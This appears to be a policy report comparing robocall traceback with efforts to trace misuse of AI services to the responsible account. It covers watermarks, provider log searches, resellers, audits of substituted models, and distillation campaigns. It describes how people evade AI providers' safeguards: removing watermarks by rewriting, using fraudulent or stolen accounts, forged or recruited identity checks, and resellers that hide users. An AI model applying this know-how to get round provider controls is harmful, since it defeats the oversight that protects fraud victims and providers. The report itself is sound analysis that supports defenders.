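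Synthetic speech is sometimes easier to match to the service that generated it. Pindrop matched the fake Biden recording to ElevenLabs, which had suspended the user's account 11 days before New Hampshire publicly named Life Corporation. But that recording was famous and a specialist company had reason to examine it, while an ordinary fraud victim may not have a recording at all.

#### Watermarks

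A provider can put a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, in the text its model writes. Google does this for Gemini with SynthID. When a model writes, it calculates how likely each possible next word is, then picks one partly at random. SynthID uses a secret key and the last few words to score the candidates, and slightly favours those with higher scores. One word isn't enough to detect the watermark, but over a few hundred words the average score should be noticeably higher than in ordinary writing, and anyone with the key can measure it.

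A short text message may contain too few words for a watermark to work. Translation or thorough rewriting can remove the watermark, and it is hard to embed one in text that the model could hardly have written differently, such as a line of code. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

Even a working watermark identifies only the provider. A provider could in theory give each customer a different key, but it would have to test a suspicious email against all of them. With 10 million customers and a test that gives a false match once in a million comparisons, about 10 innocent customers would match by chance. It seems more practical to use a single watermark to find the provider and then search that provider's logs for the account.

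#### Searching the logs

Log searches work best with an exact quotation. Even a dozen consecutive words can be enough to find one answer among billions, if the provider still has it. If the scammer has edited the text, the provider must search for similar passages, which takes more computing and returns more false matches. Providers typically keep the text for about 30 days, and for some business customers they keep none.

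The search also has to separate what the model wrote from what users typed. People who receive a suspicious email often paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it's a scam, so a search that includes users' messages would find victims too. A provider can avoid most of these matches by searching only the answers the model wrote before the email arrived, but a false match could still expose a stranger's private conversation.

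Investigators had an easier task in a case that Forbes reported in October 2025, because they knew the provider and had the exact prompts, which few fraud victims would. A suspected administrator of child-abuse websites had told an undercover American agent that he used ChatGPT, and shared some of his prompts. Agents then obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on whoever had entered them. Even so, they identified the suspect from other personal details he had told the agent.

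#### Sharing between companies

An investigator who doesn't know which AI provider to ask could ask all of them. They could search for the same passage at the same time, so if ten providers each took 24 hours, the whole search would take one day. A telephone trace has to go one company at a time because, as Bercu explained to the House, each phone company knows only who sent it the call.

But asking more companies raises the risk of a false match. If each search had a 1% chance of a false match, ten searches would have nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one. And if all ten companies found nothing, the investigator still wouldn't know whether the scammer had used an open-weight model, edited the text or written it without any AI. By contrast, when a carrier has no record of a call it should have handled, the ITG has good reason to suspect the carrier.

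Sharing works much better when companies have agreed on a common fingerprint. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child-abuse reports, in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 (84%) of them, software had matched an upload to the digital fingerprint of a known abuse image. Many people may pass on the same file, so a fingerprint made once can be useful to every company. But a model can write each scam email differently, so an exact fingerprint of one wouldn't match the next.

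AI companies might do better to exchange account details, such as payment cards, IP addresses and the web addresses that scammers use. These stay the same across messages and could show that one group is dividing its work among several models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement could help companies warn each other, but it doesn't give fraud victims anyone to call or require providers to search their logs.

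Telephone companies also have clearer legal protection than AI companies when they share customer records. The Communications Act lets them do so to protect users and other carriers from fraud, and the FCC has confirmed that answering a traceback request doesn't break its privacy rules. Even so, Bercu (2025) complained to the Senate in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* that privacy regulation and other legal concerns still discourage companies in different industries from sharing information about fraud, and AI companies have the same worry.

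One way to reduce the risk is to share less information. The Industry Traceback Group's *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* (2026) proposes a system for Southeast Asia in which carriers would tell each other only which company had handed them a call. The police would get the customer's identity separately, under national law. Similarly, an AI provider could confirm that it had produced a passage and preserve the relevant log, but release the customer's name only in response to a legal order. Waiting for the order would add a delay at the end, but the provider would no longer delete the evidence at the 30-day limit while investigators waited.

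### One company or several

When a customer deals directly with a known provider, the provider can find the account from a request ID or an API key, if the investigator has one. This could take minutes, because it requires a single database search and nobody has to ask another company. Checking the result and getting legal approval to release it will usually take longer.

If the customer bought access through a reseller, the same search identifies only the reseller's account. Identifying the customer then depends on the reseller's records and its willingness to search them. The provider has no legal power to demand those records, although a contract may give it some leverage. The reseller may also have bought its access from another reseller. Because there is no legal deadline for an answer, a trace could stop permanently at an uncooperative reseller.

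App companies can make tracing easier by attaching a scrambled user ID to each request, and OpenAI's API has a field for this. OpenAI doesn't learn the user's name from the ID, but it can see that a hundred suspicious requests came from the same user and give the app company an exact ID to look up. Originating telephone providers add a similar identifier to signed calls. In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, Rupy (2026), a lawyer who helped develop the ITG, says the data from signed calls has helped investigators find the source faster. Both methods depend on the company closest to the user assigning IDs honestly. A reseller that wanted to protect a bad customer could change that customer's ID every day.

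If the reseller won't answer, the provider can still cut it off, as Voxbeam did with its supplier. This might take minutes and would stop the misuse through that account, but it would also cut off all the reseller's lawful users. The person responsible would remain unidentified and could sign up somewhere else.

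## Can a provider's word about its customers be trusted?

When a carrier gives a call an A-level attestation, or a reseller promises to screen its users, it makes a claim about people the next company in the chain can't see. The claim is very easy to make, and a carrier that skips the checks can still give its calls an A.

Attestation gaming means vouching for a customer without checking, because vouching takes little effort, brings in business or seldom leads to punishment. A company can also vouch wrongly because it misread the rules or because the customer deceived it. Clearer rules should reduce honest mistakes and better checks should catch more deception, but neither will do much about a company that prefers not to find out who its customers are or what they are doing.

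Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". In its May 2026 notice, the FCC worried that some carriers in effect sell higher attestation grades, for example by requiring a customer to buy another product first. It asked whether anyone had evidence of this.

### False grades on traced calls

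Only the company that puts a call on the internet-based telephone network may give it an A or a B. The ITG can check whether this rule was followed by tracing the call to its originating provider and seeing whether that company signed it.

In 2024, the provider that signed the call was also the one that originated it in 55% of the Industry Traceback Group's findings. In 336 traces, about 7% of the 5,014 the group ran in the United States that year, a company other than the originating provider had given the call an A-level attestation. Nine companies had given A-level attestations to calls that never passed through them.

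The figures for 2025 come from TransNexus' summary of an ITG briefing to FCC staff. The originating provider had signed the call in 65% of traces, an improvement. But about 1,000 traces involved an A or B attestation from a company nearer the person called, and about 75 involved a spoofed number with an A. Some signers again weren't in the call path, and a few had used a revoked certificate.

The 1,000 is probably the more worrying number, because a company that receives a call from another carrier normally can't know who the caller is. Some of these cases may still be innocent, because a reseller that owns no network can't sign calls in the usual way. The wholesaler that carries its calls signs them instead, and the two may disagree about which of them "originated" the call.

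Many of the 75 spoofed calls may not be gaming, although they look like the clearest cases of it. TransNexus also reports about 45 traces of spoofed A-grade calls that came from hacked calling platforms. If those 45 are among the 75, that leaves only about 30 calls for which the carrier might have known the A grade was wrong.

The FCC seems undecided about what causes improper grades. Its notice calls vague rules the "primary cause" and, one paragraph later, calls bad providers the "main driver". Both are plausible, because the technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a customer's right to use a number. Honest carriers can therefore reach different answers, and dishonest ones have an excuse for giving improper grades.

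### False grades on other calls

Companies that analyse calls have studied much larger samples. The FCC's notice quotes the first four findings below, and the last comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

| Source | Calls examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| American Bankers Association | 12,900 calls spoofing 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers | More than half had an A or B |
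| Transaction Network Services | Calls from invalid numbers at some of the largest carriers, early 2025 | About 8% had an A |
| Transaction Network Services | Calls from invalid numbers at other carriers, early 2025 | 57% had an A |
| Numeracle | Illegal calls | 48% had an A |
| TransNexus | Calls signed by the ten most prolific robocall signers, August 2026 | 71% had an A |

The findings on invalid numbers are the best evidence of false grades. Nobody can have a right to use an invalid number, so an A on such a call is wrong whatever the customer told the carrier. A carrier could catch this error with a simple automatic check, so its frequency outside the largest carriers suggests that many companies give calls an A by default.

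Numeracle's figure is much weaker evidence, because a scammer can legally rent a number and make illegal calls that are correctly graded A. Tom Walker, the former telephone fraud investigator, examined 1.77 million complaints about unwanted calls. In 74% of them, the caller's number belonged to one of 23 companies that mainly sell internet telephone numbers, though these companies seem to control only 19% of the assigned number ranges. Commsrisk reports that Walker therefore doubts that spoofing is the main source of losses. If he is right, many scam calls would still get an A even if providers graded every call honestly.

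On average, calls with better grades are less likely to be robocalls. In TransNexus' August data, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But a carrier that relied on the grade alone would trust signers that give robocalls an A, and those are the signers it should worry about most.

### The signing gap

Many calls arrive unsigned and so carry no grade. Transaction Network Services (TNS, 2026) reports that 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest US telecom companies was signed in 2025, compared with only 17.5% between smaller carriers. Across the carriers that use TransNexus' software, 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, the highest share the company has recorded.

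TNS attributes the gap mostly to older equipment, which can't carry a signature and is expensive for a small carrier to replace. TNS has a reason to emphasise this problem, because it sells a service that helps with the change. The gap doesn't seem to be closing. TNS (2025) reported that 86% of the largest carriers' calls were signed in 2024, and that the share of signed calls between smaller carriers fell by nearly a quarter that year.

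Older equipment also lets a dishonest signer hide its identity. TransNexus says in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) that it suspects some signers deliberately route calls over older networks so that their signatures are lost on the way. The signer can then say that it signed the call, as the rules require, but the recipient's carrier never learns who signed it.

### Why a false signature still helps

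A false A-level attestation misleads the carrier that receives the call, but it still identifies the company that signed it, and that company can't easily deny having signed. STI-GA, which governs call signing, argues in *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026) that the system's main purpose is to help investigators find the responsible carrier, and it leaves punishment to the government.

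Signatures also let investigators look for patterns. One false A could be a mistake, but thousands from the same signer are hard to explain that way. Investigators may have fairly few carriers to check. ZipDX, a conference-calling company that has studied robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%.

The designers of STIR/SHAKEN expected carriers to use such patterns to build a reputation for each signer, and to treat calls from bad signers differently. That requires carriers to act on what they learn. SK Teleco never identified the customers behind 16 traced calls. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other carriers had learned of SK Teleco's role through repeated tracebacks but kept carrying its calls.

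### The promises AI companies rely on

AI and compute providers also accept other companies' word about customers, in at least four situations.

The first is a customer's statement of purpose. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber*, the application form for its security models, requires an organisation to identify itself and explain its professional use, and warns that inaccurate or incomplete answers may delay or prevent access. The penalty for lying is mild, but OpenAI can compare the stated purpose with what the customer then asks the model to do. Telephone carriers and compute providers usually can't make that comparison.

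An organisation may also vouch for its staff. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that when OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme in April 2026, individuals verified their own identity, while businesses could request access for a whole team. OpenAI may therefore know much less about the employee using its service than about the employer. But the employer is probably a fairly good source, because it knows its staff from hiring and paying them and would suffer if one of them used its account for a crime.

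A reseller has much less reason to be careful because, like an originating carrier, it earns more when its customers send more traffic. It can promise a model provider that it screens its users, but the provider can't tell a screened user from an unscreened one.

The weakest assurance may be the one given for chip exports to China, where the exporter passes on the buyer's description of how the buyer will check remote users. After delivering the chips, the exporter has little commercial reason to ask about those users. The rule for these exports dates only from January 2026, and there seems to be no public record yet of how often such descriptions are false.

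### Remote identity checks

A provider can check a customer's identity more easily than their purpose. OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses Persona to check individuals who want trusted access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID, further know-your-customer checks, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

In a typical remote check, software examines a picture of the customer's identity document for signs of forgery, then compares the photo on it with a live selfie. If a verified person later hands the account to someone else, the provider has to notice that the account's activity no longer fits its owner.

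Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many forged documents its checks catch, so outsiders can't say how reliable the checks are. Even a check that catches most forgeries may not be enough if a forger can keep trying. If a check stops 90% of forgeries and treats each attempt separately, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. A provider can reduce that chance considerably by recognising repeat faces and devices.

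The telephone evidence suggests that simple failures may matter more than clever forgeries. In 2024 the ITG repeatedly found impostors posing as established telephone companies, sometimes with look-alike web addresses, probably to get past other carriers' checks. Commsrisk reports that a company called Chase Tech filed a medical journal article about hysterectomies as its plan for limiting robocalls, a problem that anyone who opened the plan would have noticed. The company's listed contact was a victim of identity theft. The FCC removed the company from its register ten months after Walker reported the theft.

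### What audits of resold models found

Two audits in 2026 tested whether unofficial resellers of AI models supplied their customers with the models they advertised.

*Real Money, Fake Models* audited 24 endpoints, each a particular model sold by a particular service, at three popular resellers. Eleven of them (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which is meant to identify a model from how it answers set questions. Another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the versions from all three resellers scored about 37%. According to the paper, a failed fingerprint test supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it.

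That caution was justified. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tried the same fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, on 16 genuine endpoints, and it wrongly flagged five. If LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine endpoints at the same rate in the first audit and caught every real substitution, about five substituted endpoints out of 24 would be enough to produce the 11 failures. The true share of substituted endpoints would then be nearer 20% than 46%. This correction is rough because the two groups tested different models and may have set up the tool differently, and Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

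The method tests a model with questions about facts so obscure that it may get them wrong. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, even when the answer is wrong, while other models answer differently. The auditor uses the official model to collect a few hundred of these questions, measures how often its answers change when the questions are repeated, and then puts the same questions to the reseller's model. Claude Opus 4.6's answers changed 4.3% of the time. The model one reseller sold under that name gave a different answer from the real one 47.9% of the time.

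Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints across six platforms, though two of the seven were close to the borderline. Six of the seven were supposed to be Claude models, the most expensive in the test. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. The method had raised no false alarms on the 16 genuine endpoints, so the 25% rate is probably the better estimate, though a mismatch can have causes other than fraud.

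None of this directly measures whether resellers screen their users. These services also aren't typical of authorised resellers. The first audit chose services that get around providers' regional restrictions, and individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 it identified. But a company that sells its own customers the wrong model is unlikely to be more honest with a model provider about who those customers are. Customers can notice bad answers, but a model provider has no comparable sign that a reseller has skipped an identity check.

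### Making false vouching costly

The FCC has asked whether to hold a carrier liable if it "knew or should have known" that an upstream provider was sending illegal calls through its network. The words "should have known" matter most, because they would prevent a carrier from avoiding liability by not checking.

The fine also has to be large enough to make up for the cases that nobody catches. Suppose a careless carrier earns $20,000 from a bad customer and saves $500 by skipping the checks. If the regulator catches one such case in 50, the fine must exceed about $1 million before checking becomes cheaper. Lingo Telecom paid roughly that much over the fake Biden calls. A large carrier could pay it, but a small one could close instead, so liability works best on companies with something to lose. It would work on a big cloud company that resells models, but would do little about an anonymous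 individual who takes payment through an app.

**Random audits.** An auditor can find unchecked customers without examining all of them. If a reseller has failed to check 10% of its customers, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one it didn't check. The FCC has asked whether carriers should undergo independent audits of how they check upstream providers, and whether those audits should be randomly timed. Random audits seem the most useful remedy for detecting gaming because they don't depend on a victim reporting a call.

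Auditors can already test resold models cheaply. Fang and colleagues' test costs less than a dollar to run, even for GPT-6 Astra, once the auditor has prepared the questions. But it checks only the model. To test a reseller's customer screening, a model provider would need a contractual right to see the reseller's records, or could send test customers with documents that should fail the checks. Audits can also be wrong, and a tool that flags five honest endpoints out of 16 would be a poor basis for punishing anyone.

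**Published scores.** TransNexus ranks the ten most prolific robocall signers every month without naming them, and Fang and colleagues didn't name the platforms they tested. Publishing the names would help honest customers avoid those companies, but a carrier that profits from a bad supplier's traffic may not care, as the SK Teleco case suggests.

Scoring also gives companies a reason to manipulate whatever is measured. If a score counts false As, a bad signer can improve its score by giving those calls a C instead. ZipDX has already given the FCC evidence that some carriers may choose too low a grade to reduce scrutiny. In August 2026 the ten worst signers sent noticeably more calls with a C, and 69% of those were robocalls. A score based on the calls themselves, whatever their grade, would be harder to manipulate.

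**Losing the right to vouch.** STI-GA can revoke the credential that a carrier needs to sign calls, but the FCC reports that it has done so permanently on its own initiative only when carriers failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. STI-GA has also revoked credentials after FCC enforcement. Some carriers accused of false grades reportedly corrected the problem, in some cases after a revocation, and got their credentials back. STI-GA doesn't appear to have suspended or removed any of the companies that issue certificates.

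The FCC thinks STI-GA relies too much on formal complaints and may be too forgiving. It proposes stricter vetting before a carrier gets a credential, and asks whether ten business days is long enough to act on evidence of wrongdoing. STI-GA replies that it has investigated every complaint, and that permanent removal should be reserved for egregious conduct. Its board is made up of industry volunteers, including some from AT&T and Comcast, and it argues that letting them judge which carriers seem untrustworthy would let companies exclude their competitors. This is a serious objection to the FCC's plan, but it doesn't apply to revoking a credential when the records show that a grade was false.

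STI-GA also points out that carriers must appear in the FCC's register before they can get a credential, and that the FCC accepts every filing. Each body in effect relies on the other to keep bad carriers out. The FCC can impose the stronger penalty, which is removal from the register. Bercu (2025), who runs the ITG, told Congress that this power gives the system "real teeth".

A model provider could stop accepting a reseller's word about its users and require each user to verify their identity with the provider directly. Anthropic did something close to this when it reviewed Google's Claude 3 customers itself. A provider wouldn't need a committee to make this change, and it wouldn't have to close the reseller's account, so lawful users could keep their access by passing an identity check. But the provider would also lose sales if users left rather than show a passport, so it has some of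 the same reasons as a carrier to overlook misuse.

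## How do barred customers get back in?

In the published cases, customers whose accounts were closed got back in by setting up a new company or account, using somebody else's identity, buying from a reseller that hid them, or breaking into a real customer's account. Telephone companies and AI providers have both seen all four of these methods.

### New companies and new accounts

The Industry Traceback Group found 714 telephone companies in its 2024 robocall traces, and 275 of them (39%) were new to it. TransNexus reports that the 2025 traces found an average of 30 or more new companies a month, which would be at least 360 over the year.

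Some of this turnover must be innocent. A small carrier can operate for years before anyone traces a call to it, so a company new to traceback isn't always new. The figures also can't show how many newcomers belong to people who ran an earlier company.

One Owl Telecom is clearer evidence. In 2023 the FCC linked it to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The companies had different names but the same staff, IP addresses and customers, and they kept routing illegal calls. The FCC also suspects that some people submit "dummy filings" to the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD) for companies that don't really operate. If the FCC removes one company, its owners could restart under the name on a spare filing. The FCC is still looking into how common these filings are.

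The FCC removed 185 companies on 6 August 2025 and another 1,203 on 25 August, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many returned, so these removals are less informative than their size suggests.

The closest thing to a follow-up is STI-GA (2026), which looked at a December 2024 FCC order against more than 2,000 deficient filings. Some companies quickly refiled and worked with the FCC to get the new filing right. Others had let a filing lapse because they had another under an affiliate's or owner's name. STI-GA found only 52 companies that might have to lose their right to sign calls, and seven had lost it by the end of 2025.

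The others didn't necessarily escape. Most of the 2,000 don't appear to have had the right to sign calls in the first place, and mergers explain some of the duplicate filings. The order mainly dealt with bad paperwork, so it provides little evidence of how hard it is to keep out someone determined to return. A removed company needs the consent of two FCC bureaus before it can refile, but its owners can avoid this requirement by filing under a new name if the FCC doesn't recognise them.

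An AI account takes much less effort to replace than a telephone company. Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined sign-ups at an AI video company that offered free trials. Over about three years, it found more than 105,000 automated attempts to register from 251 IP addresses. Okta doesn't say how many succeeded.

### Did the callers really leave foreign companies?

The share of traces ending abroad fell from about half in 2020 to under 10% in 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because companies report their own location. Most of the companies that were new in 2025 listed a US location in their RMD filings.

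Suppose that 50 out of 100 traces end at foreign companies. If 40 of those companies register an American address, the foreign share falls to 10% even though no caller has moved. The figures are also based on the telephone company's location, not the caller's, so a caller abroad who buys service directly from a company in Texas would count as an American case.

Part of the fall is probably real, though. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025) says that criminals moved away from foreign internet-based providers as tracing and enforcement improved. The Industry Traceback Group has traced hundreds of scam calls to suspected SIM boxes, devices that place calls through ordinary mobile SIM cards. The group has also changed the mix of calls it chooses to trace. To separate these causes, someone would have to check who owns a sample of the supposedly American companies and where those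 companies work.

### Other people's identities

In 2025 the traces also led to RMD filings made under the stolen identities of telephone companies and other businesses. The Industry Traceback Group had found impostors a year earlier, some with look-alike web addresses. They were especially common in traces of calls that impersonated government agencies, utilities and banks.

An impostor of this kind can pass a check that only looks up a company's name, because the real company is in the register. The group now places responsibility on the provider that identified the impostor as its supplier. This seems fair, since that provider did business with the impostor and could have telephoned the real company.

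AI providers face a similar problem with people. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises an investigation by Zilan Qian of the newsletter ChinaTalk into the market that gives people in China access to American models. Qian reports that intermediaries forge identity documents to get through customer checks and that, if this fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person.

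A person recruited to open an account is harder to detect than a forged passport, because the document is genuine and the face matches it. A better scanner wouldn't help. The provider could notice only later, if the account's use doesn't fit its owner. Neither Uren nor the AI companies say how many accounts were opened this way.

Buyers in this market also get cheated. One seller offered Okta's researchers a new account with the AI video company for $40, and said it was better than a hacked one because hacked accounts were more likely to be shut down. The offer was a scam, and a well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller for defrauding customers.

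### Resellers that hide their users

A barred customer who uses a reseller doesn't have to open an account with the provider. The reseller opens the accounts, and when the provider bans one, the reseller moves its users to another.

The best evidence from the telephone side comes from the Industry Traceback Group, which says that companies responding to traceback requests increasingly claim they can't find the traced call on their networks. Sometimes they may be right, because the company that named them was wrong or had been dealing with an impostor. In other cases they may be protecting their customer. Either way, the trace can stop before it reaches the caller.

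In AI, the resellers that serve users in China are often called "transfer stations". They collect requests from many users and pass them on through their own accounts. Okta found services charging 70–90% less than the official subscription price. One openly explained that it could charge its users 5–15% of the official price because it used accounts with the $100 of free credit that AWS gives new customers. Okta could see from a badly configured page that it had 881 users.

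Resellers have other ways to keep prices low. They split one subscription among several people, and some sell records of their users' conversations to companies that train models. Some also substitute a cheaper model, as the audits of resold access found.

A reseller's account combines traffic from unrelated customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that someone used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The application took about an hour. Anthropic found that the account relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The logins came through proxies (computers that pass on other people's traffic) that a banned group of accounts had also used. The name on the account would not have identified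 the person writing the application.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest published cases of customers evading a ban involve distillation. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 it disclosed three distillation campaigns, which varied greatly in size and used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after | What led Anthropic to it |
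|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Coordinated traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

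Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The companies reached Claude through resellers, which got access both directly from Anthropic and through other companies' clouds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. As Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

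Other American companies have reported similar attempts. The Hacker News mentions that Google disrupted attacks that used more than 100,000 prompts to copy Gemini's reasoning.

#### The later cases

The bans didn't end the campaigns. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The periods overlap, so the totals can't be added.

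Alibaba's traffic came through two main pools of accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies seem to have shared a reseller.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its Kimi model's. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. These customers did not know they were using Claude, so tracing a request to one of them would have led to someone who had not tried to evade a ban.

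According to Anthropic, MiniMax became a reseller itself by setting up a shell company that doesn't disclose its owner and sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic thinks the purpose is to collect users' conversations for training, which is plausible, but it infers this from the choice of models.

#### What the accused companies and China say

Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies accused in February did not immediately respond to Reuters. Alibaba had not responded to the state-owned Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation was common across the industry and Anthropic wanted to hold China back.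 In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime of training on Claude conversations it had bought from data vendors.

In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as lacking any evidence and said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). Shen reported that researchers outside the Chinese government also saw a lack of evidence (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

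American security agencies took Anthropic's side. In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and described how the companies switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The dates partly support the sceptics. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total, because of the June suspension. That is enough time to collect data for a last round of training, but not to build a model from scratch.

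Whether the fraudulent accounts existed is a separate question from how much Claude contributed to Kimi K3. The ministry didn't discuss the accounts in its statement. Anthropic has its own records of them, so its counts are probably about right. Its identification of the companies behind them is harder to judge because it has published a summary of the evidence, not the request data. But the three separate matches to staff, payments and product plans are unlikely to all be coincidences.

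### Hacked customers

In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, providers reported that the customer had been hacked. These reports are claims, not findings, and providers have a reason to make them, because they would be at fault for choosing a bad customer. But some cases are certainly real, such as the hacked calling platform behind some of the spoofed A-grade calls in 2025.

Unlike a new account, a hacked one gives an intruder the real customer's good record and spending limits, and that customer gets the bill.

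Anthropic describes a case involving people it links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. The hackers stole AI API keys from their targets during several break-ins, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic's records would at first have pointed to the company whose key was stolen.

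Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI service is the best-known attempt to go after the people as well as the accounts. The group it sued used the stolen keys and also sold access to others, along with instructions for making images that the service forbids. After Microsoft seized the group's website and the court papers became public, some members began blaming one another. A ban would have cut off access through the stolen keys, but it couldn't have produced that kind of evidence. Few providers could afford to do this for every group, and the people Microsoft eventually named were all outside the United States.

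Okta recommends replacing permanent API keys with credentials that expire soon after they are issued. It sells a product that does this, but the advice is sound because a thief can do much less harm with a key in an hour than in three weeks.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips have often been able to rent them, and until recently many didn't need to hide. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an AWS account with access to Nvidia chips that the United States doesn't allow companies to ship to China. The university bought it through an intermediary. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

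Both arrangements appear to have been legal, because the export rules covered shipping the chips but not using them remotely. AI services have had a similar gap. The Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google were serving the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to the Chinese military. OpenAI said it forbids direct use from China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its services from supported countries.

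Better identity checks wouldn't have stopped any of this, since the providers presumably knew who was paying. The rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a licence for large chip customers with a Chinese parent company. Those customers now have a reason to hide their parent company, so shell companies could become more common in chip rental.

### When does it pay to replace an account?

A barred customer will keep coming back as long as each new account is worth more than it costs. If an account yields a value of *v* dollars a day, after any fees, and lasts *T* days before the provider bans it, then replacing it pays as long as

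*v* × *T* > *C*,

where *C* is the full cost of getting the next account, including documents, payment details and anything the customer loses in the ban.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They assume an account worth $20 a day that lasts ten days and costs $40 to replace.

| Measure | Value before the ban | Cost of the next account | Does replacing it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $40 | Yes |
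| ID check that adds $60 | $200 | $100 | Yes |
| $200 deposit, lost in a ban | $200 | $240 | No |
| Limit of $3 a day for new accounts | $30 | $40 | No |
| Linking accounts, so that each lasts one day | $20 | $40 | No |

**ID checks** only make it more expensive to get back in, by an amount that depends on the price of a false document or of a stranger willing to verify the account. They matter more if each person can verify just one account, as at OpenAI, because someone who wants 25,000 accounts then needs 25,000 people or convincing documents. Even at $100 each, the total would be $2.5 million, which a company the size of Alibaba could easily pay, though a small-time fraudster might well give up.

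**Deposits** can be as large as the provider likes. Honest customers eventually get the money back, but they have to raise it first, and they lose it if the provider bans them by mistake. Many AI companies do the opposite and give new customers free credit. If a new account costs $40 and comes with $100 of credit, a barred customer in effect gains $60 by opening another, even if the account has no other use. Providers could fix this fairly simply by holding back the credit until they know more about the customer.

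**Volume limits** make an account less useful when the provider knows least about it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. This would catch a small number of very busy accounts but work less well against a large pool. The 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June accusation come to about 1,150 per account, or 26 a day over the 45 days. Many accounts must have been active for only part of that time, so their daily use was higher, but an ordinary programmer could still use Claude that much. At their peak, however, Alibaba's accounts averaged up to about 860 exchanges a day, and a limit would have reduced that substantially. A patient operator can also open accounts early and leave them unused until the limit no longer applies.

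**Linking accounts by behaviour** shortens an account's life and destroys accounts the operator has paid for but not yet used. If every ban also removes one unused account, the cost of replacement doubles. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a particular organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This looks like the best of the four measures against a large operation, though Alibaba's second pool survived the ban on the first. Linking also carries the most obvious risk of error, because unrelated customers of the same reseller look connected.

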